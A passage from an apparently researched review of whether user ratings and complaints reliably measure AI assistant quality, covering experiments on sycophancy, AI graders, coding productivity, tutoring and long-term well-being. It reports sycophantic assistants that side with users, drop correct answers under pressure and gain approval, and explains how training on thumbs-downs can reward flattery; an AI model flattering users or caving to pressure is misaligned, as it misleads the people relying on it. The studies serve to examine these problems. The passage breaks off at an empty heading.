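Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, either after seeing the complaint or from the original question alone, and the small models were trained on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved results in three of four comparisons on a set of short, simple questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, in one case by 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

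Wang and colleagues had better results with complaints. They showed the model each complaint, had it write a new answer, and trained it to prefer that answer to the one the user had criticised. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method, which trained the same model to imitate answers that had satisfied users, lowered its score to 37.9.

This comparison suggests that complaints are more useful than thanks for training a model. But the answers that satisfied users came from older GPT models, so the newer model may have become worse by imitating weaker answers, even if users were sincerely thankful for them. Both studies also relied on AI graders to score the trained models.

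Implicit feedback retains some of the bias of thumbs ratings. The classifier behind the WildChat labels was trained to recognize satisfaction using conversations that users had rated with thumbs. Its labels cover many more people, but they still rely on signs typical of the few who give ratings.

Chang and colleagues studied how to infer preferences without using words, by recording how paid participants moved their mouse and eyes while reading two answers. A preference model given only the text predicted their choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the movement data raised its accuracy to 64%. This method could capture the reactions of people who never rate anything, but it would still predict only which answer they liked.

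### What users notice that AI judges miss

The argument for keeping user feedback is that users have information the company's models lack. The AI judge used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues often missed problems that feedback had fixed. It seemed to favor improvements in style, while feedback led to more changes in content. The researchers think the disappointing results of Liu's team are largely due to the grading.

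The judge's mistakes also weren't random. When the same model both repaired and judged faulty answers, it recognised the properly repaired answer 88% of the time if it could make the repair without help, but only 72% of the time if it had needed feedback. A model therefore tends to miss the same faults whether it is writing or judging, so adding more AI judges of the same kind won't correct the problem.

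In the test most relevant to thumbs ratings, researchers inserted errors into good answers and varied the detail in their feedback. They told the model how to fix the error, what the error was, or only that the answer was wrong, which is close to a thumbs-down.

| What the model was told | Errors fixed by a large model | Errors fixed by a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
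| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even the bare complaint helped, but it helped the large model only about a third as much as a full explanation did. These figures are a best case, because every complaint was true. Real users sometimes object to correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show what a model does to a correct answer when a user says it is wrong.

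The title *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* overstates the paper's results. The large model addressed most real complaints without seeing them, so it needed the user for only a minority of problems. By the researchers' automatic check, only 48% of complaints pointed to something that would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan.

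Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on the feedback. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, which would mean that Liu's team underestimated it. To test this, the trained models would have to be graded by people or on measured results, because AI judges may be unreliable.

### When a thumbs-down is good evidence

A thumbs-down is most useful when the user can see the fault. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's programming answers are faulty, and that 5% of users who get a faulty answer press thumbs-down, compared with 0.2% of those whose code works. Out of 100,000 answers, the faulty ones receive 1,000 thumbs-downs and the working ones 160, so 86% of the thumbs-downs mark a fault.

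Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers about family quarrels, and 20% of them are unduly flattering. Flattered users rarely object, so only 0.2% of them press thumbs-down, compared with 1% of users who get a fair but less welcome answer. The flattering answers then receive 40 thumbs-downs and the fair ones 800. Fewer than 5% of the thumbs-downs go to flattering answers, and a developer who trained the assistant to avoid thumbs-downs would make it more flattering.

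The figures are invented, but the research supports the distinction they illustrate. Programmers find out quickly whether their code runs, though *Reading Between the Lines* acknowledges that even they can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. In the Claude ratings, users had no similarly quick way to check whether a partner was manipulative or a conspiracy was real.

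Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers Liu and colleagues sampled, and were about as common among criticised answers as among others. These written complaints therefore give little support to the objection that users give thumbs-downs mostly because assistants refuse harmful requests.

The absence of a thumbs-down is weak evidence that an answer is sound, even where a thumbs-down is strong evidence of a fault. In the programming example, 19,000 of the 20,000 faulty answers receive no thumbs-down. A developer can therefore use thumbs-downs to find faults worth investigating, but not to estimate how many faults there are.

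A complaint is much more valuable when it includes a reason, because the developer can check that reason. *Feedback by Design* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating feedback as a label without asking why users so seldom explain what went wrong, and studies how the design of a chat window could help them do so. Later feedback can also report results. A user who writes "I sent it and regretted it instantly" about a message Claude drafted is describing something that neither the user nor an AI judge could have known at the time of drafting.

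## Experiments that compare users' verdicts with measured results

Researchers can't tell from Claude's records how the same users would have rated a different answer. They can find out by randomly assigning each person an assistant, then recording both the person's opinion of it and a measured result, such as an exam mark or the time a task took. In several such experiments, people preferred an assistant that helped them no more than the alternative, or that may have harmed them. People's preferences are often clearer in these experiments than the difference in results.

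### Advice about quarrels

Before testing people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how readily 11 language models take the user's side in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases. The Decoder reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The comparison on general advice excludes answers that took no clear side, which were the majority for a typical model, so the high rates don't mean that the models approved of nearly everything people told them.

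Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

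The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the assistant took their side.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
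| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who were told they were right became surer of it and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet they thought the replies were better. After the live chats, they also trusted the affirming version more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants called both versions objective equally often, so they did not seem to notice that the affirming one was one-sided.

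Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person, and Cheng and colleagues checked whether it contained an apology or an admission of fault. It did in 75% of cases after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Nobody sent these messages, but the advice affected what people wrote as well as their stated willingness to apologise.

The second experiment also shows that ratings can change when the advice doesn't. The researchers gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who were told a person had written the reply rated it 0.64 points higher. But the researchers found no difference in how much the reply influenced the two groups, so a user's low opinion of an assistant is little protection against its advice.

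Whether the affirming version gave worse advice depends on who was right in the conflict. For the imagined dilemmas, this can be judged by the Reddit readers' verdict, though that only reflects popular opinion. The live chats had no such standard, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the disapproving version was misleading.

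The experiments also had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore mean that people enjoy being told they are right, dislike being condemned by an assistant, or both. The team surveyed people right after the advice, so it couldn't observe what happened to the relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues later followed people for three weeks.

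### Political conversations

People were also poor judges of one-sidedness when they talked about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, both before and after the chat.

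*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot left views 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, though they followed a single short conversation.

Participants preferred the affirming chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the questioning one highly biased. Both had instructions to lean one way, and participants noticed the bias only when it went against their own views. A company that asked users to report bias would therefore mostly get reports about assistants that disagree with users.

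In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some versions of an affirming chatbot gave facts that supported the user's view, and others offered only validation. Views became more extreme mainly because of the selective facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. If a company removed compliments in response to complaints about flattery, its users might enjoy the conversations less and still become more extreme, because the selective facts would remain.

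*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines selective evidence with a puzzle that has a right answer. Participants tried to discover the rule behind sets of numbers. Some received random examples of the true rule, which could contradict their guess. An assistant that picks examples to suit the user's guess never shows them one that contradicts it. Among the 105 people who used GPT without special instructions, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds.

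A more extreme political view isn't necessarily mistaken, so the experiments by Rathje and colleagues show error more clearly in people's views of themselves. After talking to the affirming chatbot, participants were more inclined to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy, which a brief chat about politics is unlikely to have improved.

GPT without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results therefore show what a deliberately affirming chatbot can do, but are weaker evidence about the one most people were using at the time.

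### More flattery without higher ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, which let them check whether people reward more flattery than an ordinary assistant gives. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable.

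In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from the assistant at least twice and revised their drafts. The researchers also tested the four versions with a simulated user that repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions.

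| Measure | Objective | No instructions | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respectfulness, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Improvement in the emails (scale of 0 to 5) | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.24 |

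After the policy discussions, people rated the objective version clearly lower than the others, but they didn't rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer who relied on these ratings would avoid the objective version, but would have no reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that ended up wrong more than 90% of the time under pressure.

One explanation is that the ordinary version was already agreeable. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a neutral assistant. People may reward an assistant for agreeing with them up to a point and then stop noticing further agreement. This also suggests that Cheng's two assistants were rated differently partly because people disliked the disapproving one.

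The emails improved by about the same amount whichever version of the assistant gave the feedback, even though people had a lower opinion of the objective version in the discussions. However, one of the two emails was a complaint about the wrong headphones, which is fairly easy to write, and a harder task might have revealed a difference. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the emails.

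The factual test was separate and participants never saw its results, so they didn't knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They may also have disliked the wording of the objective version's disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. The objective version left people less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. That could benefit someone who had been too sure, but it is unlikely to feel helpful at the time.

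### Choosing investments

Investment advice allows a stricter comparison, because an expert can work out which stocks suit a given investor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), volunteers at a university played investors with particular needs, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. Each volunteer told an AI adviser what the investor wanted, then discussed four stocks with it and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three requirements it met. The researchers calculated the correlation between the volunteer's ranking and the expert's, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if the volunteer ranks at random.

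In one experiment, 31 people each tried two advisers with different personas. The extroverted adviser was cheerful and tended to pass over a stock's serious drawbacks. The conscientious one was more negative and uncertain but gave a more balanced account. Participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.12 with an expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser in future, rating it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one.

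The evidence for the preference is stronger than the evidence for a difference in advice. The preference remains significant after correcting for the seven questions the volunteers answered. The paper gives no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26, and rankings of only four stocks vary a lot by chance. If people ranked at random, the averages of two groups of 30 would typically differ by about 0.15, so a gap of 0.14 is weak evidence that the extrovert gave worse advice.

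Volunteers also rated the two advisers' suggestions nearly the same, and their overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. They mainly wanted to talk to the extrovert again.

In the second experiment, 29 people compared an adviser that used the investor's stated needs with one that ignored them. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 for the adviser that used the needs and 0.11 for the one that ignored them. The participants gave the two advisers almost identical scores for understanding their needs, 5.7 and 5.8, although only the first adviser had any information about them.

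Users' ratings agreed with the measured results on one question. They gave the personalised adviser 6.0 for providing the financial knowledge they needed and the other adviser 5.5. This was the only one of seven questions with a statistically significant difference, and at the usual threshold one such result in seven could be due to chance.

Personalisation could also backfire. When the adviser had misunderstood most of what the investor wanted, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to favour the stocks the expert considered less suitable. The volunteers were playing a role with no money at stake, so they had less reason than real investors to question the advice. The adviser was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a current model might misunderstand people less often.

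### How much time programmers save

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers judge a coding assistant's effect on their productivity. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

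Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

A plausible explanation for this error is that the developers never did the same task both ways. They could see how long a task took with AI, but they had to guess how long it would have taken without it. Politeness to the tool is a less likely explanation, because economists and machine-learning experts who took no part in the tasks made an even larger error, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

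The trial's figures also came from the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues collected screen recordings to check that developers followed the rules and to study how they spent their time. The contrast is therefore partly between two kinds of self-report. The researchers found a slowdown by comparing the times reported for randomly assigned tasks, but the same developers missed it when they gave an overall impression.

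The developers' belief may have become more accurate since then, because the tools have improved. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include no change, with the first ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase and the second from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

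METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. AI may have helped most with that work. METR concludes that the newer tools probably speed developers up, but it can't determine from the trial by how much.

In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. That would be a 67% cut in time, far more than either trial found, although the people and tools were different. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the first trial found a slowdown. Both could be true, because work can become more valuable without getting faster. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because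 they had its earlier findings in mind.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' productivity with language models' scores on standard programming tests. In the experiment, 243 people wrote code with one of seven models, either through a chat window or through suggestions as they typed. Models with better scores made people more productive, but the gain in productivity was not proportional to the gain in score, so the scores were a poor guide to how much more a model would help. Those models are now long out of date, and the relationship may be different for systems that complete whole tasks alone.

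### What pupils thought they had learned

Similarly, pupils can misjudge an AI tutor because finishing an exercise feels like learning how to do it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied this at a high school in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* describes the three groups, which totalled nearly 1,000 pupils. During mathematics practice, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only its usual materials, such as the textbook.

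GPT Base and GPT Tutor both improved pupils' work during practice. The researchers then took the tools away and gave everyone an exam. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the group without AI. Many GPT Base users had asked for solutions and copied them.

| Group | What pupils believed, compared with pupils without AI | Exam result, compared with pupils without AI |
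|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | Learned just as much | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | Did significantly better | No detectable difference |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that both groups overestimated the benefit. The GPT Base users didn't notice that they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor users thought they had improved when their exam results showed no improvement.

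But the pupils' beliefs did put the two tools in the right order. Pupils had a higher opinion of their performance after GPT Tutor than after GPT Base, and GPT Tutor was the less harmful tool. A company using these beliefs to choose between the tools would have chosen correctly, but a school using them to decide whether to introduce either tool would have been misled. It would have expected a benefit from GPT Tutor, which gave none, and no harm from GPT Base, which did harm.

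This makes pupils' opinions more useful for choosing between tools than for measuring how much a tool helps, at least when the tools differ as much as these did. But the volunteer investors, who each used two advisers, could hardly tell which one had correct information about what they wanted.

### Whether it helps to be able to check

Users in these experiments gave wrong verdicts even when they could check the work, so the experiments don't support a simple rule that being able to check narrows the gap between verdicts and measured results. The developers in METR's trial could test their code, and other programmers usually reviewed it before it went into the project, but the developers were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study misjudged the work itself, approving nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs even though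 they could run the code.

How much to trust a user's verdict depends on what the user can check. A developer can see that a program runs, and a pupil can see that an exercise is finished, but neither can see how the work would have gone without the assistant. Estimates of time saved or learning gained depend on that comparison, so a thumbs-up for "this code works" deserves more trust than a survey answer about hours saved, even when both come from the same careful person.

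Users who ask for advice about a quarrel often can't check it. The chat contains only their side of the story, and they learn later, if at all, whether an apology would have helped. The volunteer investors were an intermediate case, because an expert could check the advice against their needs but they lacked the knowledge to do so themselves.

The gaps between users' verdicts and measured results can't be compared across fields, because one study measured minutes, another a correlation between rankings and another the strength of an opinion. Researchers could test whether checking results makes ratings more accurate by giving everyone the same mixture of good and bad answers and letting a random half check the results before rating them. If checking helps, that half should rate the bad answers lower than the other half does. Adding a group that works without the assistant would show whether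 checking also improves people's estimates of how much the assistant helped.

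## Randomised trials that followed users for weeks

The experiments on quarrels and politics recorded people's opinions only right after a conversation. In a few newer trials, researchers followed people for days or weeks. They collected ratings after each conversation, as a company would, and later asked the same people about their health, mood or relationships. On the whole, the assistants that people enjoyed most at the time had no measurable benefit for them later.

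### A month with a friendlier assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The assistant was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in five versions that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in its bond with the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

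Written instructions give only rough control over friendliness, and users can undo them by asking the model to behave differently. The team instead changed the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *steering vector* $v$, a list of numbers that captures the difference between friendly and formal answers, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state $h$:

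$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The five versions had $\lambda$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. When simulated users asked for a different style, the steered versions hardly changed, while models that relied on written instructions changed a lot.

The team also chose at random whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or debated British policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. After every conversation, people rated the assistant from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

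After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions (those with $\lambda$ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session as the novelty wore off, and ratings of the colder ones had risen by about 0.19.

| Measure | Average lead of the friendlier versions | Change over the month |
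|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, within chance | No clear change |
| Mood after talking (points out of 100) | +2.5 | Lead shrank |
| Feeling understood by the assistant (0–100) | +10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | Lead grew |
| Emotional health at the end (standard deviations) | 0.00 | – |
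| Social health at the end (standard deviations) | +0.04, within chance | – |

The two health scores come from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, which people answered before and after the month. The result for emotional health rules out a difference of much more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The friendlier versions put people in a better mood right after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month and didn't lead to better health.

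A developer who relied on first-day ratings to choose between these versions would overestimate how much more engaging people would find the friendlier ones after a month. Those ratings still ranked the versions correctly, since the friendlier ones were ahead after twenty sessions. Later ratings would correct the size of the lead, but they would not show that neither kind of assistant had improved people's health more than the other.

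Helpfulness ratings were more accurate, since people found the friendlier versions no more helpful and their health was no better. Similarly, people at first liked the emotional conversations more than the political ones and found them more engaging. But over the whole month they rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health ended slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations.

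That doesn't necessarily mean the emotional conversations did harm. In a second trial, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people from the same pool talk to the assistant in one session and return about a month later. People who had spent the month on emotional conversations had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had debated policy had better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful. But they didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

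People found the version with friendliness set to 0.5 most engaging and liked the friendliest version less. The team also scored 100 commercial and open models for friendliness. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3, close to the most appealing level. This would be expected if developers had been selecting for immediate approval, though they may also have made their models friendlier for other reasons.

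The steering also affected sycophancy, which rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the friendliest in separate tests over a wider range of settings. Some of the friendlier versions' early appeal may therefore have come from agreement rather than warmth.

### Liking, wanting and the goodbye test

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the urge to continue or return. The two usually go together, but not always. Someone may keep reaching for their phone at night although they no longer enjoy what they find there. Addiction researchers use this distinction to explain why people pursue a drug that gives them less and less pleasure.

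Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this separation. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant, and wanting mainly by how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad the conversations were finished. With the friendlier versions, liking fell over the month while this sadness rose. People who had used these versions also rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek companionship from AI in future.

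Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. Some of this may have been regret at the end of a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. But that would not explain why sadness rose faster with the friendlier versions, since everyone received the same pay.

Because people may answer such questions to please the researchers, the team added a test of behaviour. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them finish at once or say goodbye to the assistant first. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had reported average sadness of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for the others.

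People could also say goodbye out of habitual politeness, as when they thank a chatbot. To estimate how common that is, the team offered the same choice to people who had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which corresponds to an increase from roughly 28% to 44% of people. If politeness alone explains the 28%, it may also explain more than half of the goodbyes after a month.

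The test doesn't clearly support the idea that friendliness causes attachment. The moderately friendly version received the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest, so the friendlier and colder versions did not differ significantly on average. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some had hoped for a warmer reply.

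Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of people, as one would hope if they were benefiting. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. The team estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would fall into this second group. The estimate was one in every 11 when comparing people who discussed emotional matters with a friendlier version to people who debated policy with a colder one. These categories count a slight rise the same as a steep one, so they don't show that 23% of users were becoming dependent in any clinical sense.

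Return visits measure something closer to wanting to use an assistant than to liking it. If wanting and liking diverge, people may return more often to an assistant that they enjoy less and that does not improve their health. Return visits would then be a worse guide than the ratings they were meant to replace.

### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied the effects of a single conversation. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the British population, and had each of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

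Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. The team combined the answers into one well-being score, on which a point is roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, small enough to be due to chance.

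An immediate survey would therefore have favoured the conversations about hobbies. This is not surprising, since talking about a debt or a failing marriage is less pleasant than talking about gardening. The less pleasant conversations brought no later benefit in this trial, although research on exposure therapy shows that discomfort during a session can come before one. The lift from talking about hobbies was short-lived, and well-being in both groups returned to about where it had started.

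At the follow-up, 76% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. A conversation can therefore affect what people do without improving how they feel, although the team relied on people's own reports.

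### Why the hobby group matters

A company that ran the same study without the hobby group would have found that three quarters of its users acted on the advice. Their answers to "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" would have been one point higher on a five-point scale than those of users who hadn't followed it, and their well-being would have improved more. The company would probably have concluded that its advice works and that it mainly needed to get more people to follow it.

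Luettgau and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the hobby group, because GPT-4o also made suggestions in those conversations.

| Two to three weeks later | Personal advice | Hobby talk |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the assistant's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much more followers than non-followers said it made them feel better (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being had improved than non-followers' | 0.11 | 0.17 |

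People who followed advice about a career or a marriage gained no more than those who followed a tip about a hobby, which suggests that advice on serious matters had no special benefit. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people. Alternatively, people who were already ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

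The question's wording encourages that answer, because it presupposes that the person followed the advice and mentions only improvement. People who ignored the advice had little reason to credit it with making them feel better, so a large gap between the two groups is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

A missing control group can also make an assistant look harmful. Between the first session and the follow-up, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. The rates were very similar in every group, including the one that had talked about hobbies, so they probably reflect ordinary changes in people's lives. If the study had included only the advice groups, a reader could easily have blamed the assistant.

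Everyone in the control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation and can't show how people would have felt with no conversation at all. It also covers one session with a general sample of adults, and the team filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. That makes it weak evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to an assistant every night.

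Some of the assistants had information about the person, such as their age, questionnaire answers and details of their problem. People with these assistants followed the advice slightly more often than people whose assistant had no such information (78% compared with 74%), and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. But they did no better than the hobby group.

### Three weeks of affirmation

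In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published five studies with 3,075 people. In the largest, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. Each participant with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. These involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so unconditional support could do real damage.

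This design compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, whereas the earlier experiments on quarrels compared an affirming assistant only with a disapproving one. Because a model with no special instructions tends to side with the user, the team added a second step that removed affirming language from the neutral version's answers. The difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups is therefore an effect of affirmation rather than criticism.

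Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did. They also felt better afterwards, felt better understood and were more determined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over time, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. If a company had collected ratings after all 12 conversations instead of one, the sycophantic version would still have scored highest.

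People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social contact outside the study, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as before and did not feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant had raised the standard by which people judged their friends and relatives. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

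The difference of 0.19 points is about 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had made no difference. The team had planned this comparison but classed it as exploratory, so it needs repeating. The group without an assistant did not fill in the weekly surveys, so we don't know whether the sycophantic version lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

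The researchers did not find several of the harms they looked for. The sycophantic version did not make people less intellectually humble or significantly more likely to think they were better than average, and the three assistants did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. This makes it less likely that people were dissatisfied with their friends because the assistant had turned them against those friends.

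The assistant did change where people wanted to go for advice. By the end, those using the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it as someone close to them. A smaller study of 592 people suggests one reason. After a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected explaining the same problem to a friend, partner or relative to take more effort, and felt less need to discuss it further. Both effects were small (about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

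### What people mean by "helpful"

The question about helpfulness was a useful check on the appeal of friendliness in Kirk's trial, but not in the three-week trial, because people there rated the sycophantic version as more helpful too. Two of the smaller studies by Ibrahim and colleagues help explain this.

In one trial, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and then rated four kinds of support. The sycophantic version scored much higher for recognising their strengths and for showing care, and somewhat higher for making them confident about what to do. It scored no higher for practical information and new perspectives. People could therefore distinguish these kinds of support when asked about each separately, whereas a single question about whether the conversation helped combines them all.

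In the other study, 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, and often that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

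Letting users choose their assistant's style is therefore unlikely to protect them from sycophancy. But participants chose after conversations of only three turns each, and nearly half preferred one of the less agreeable versions. A question such as "Did you learn anything new?" might distinguish the versions better than "Which do you prefer?", though the study did not test whether the answers predict a later benefit.

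### Amount of use and later well-being

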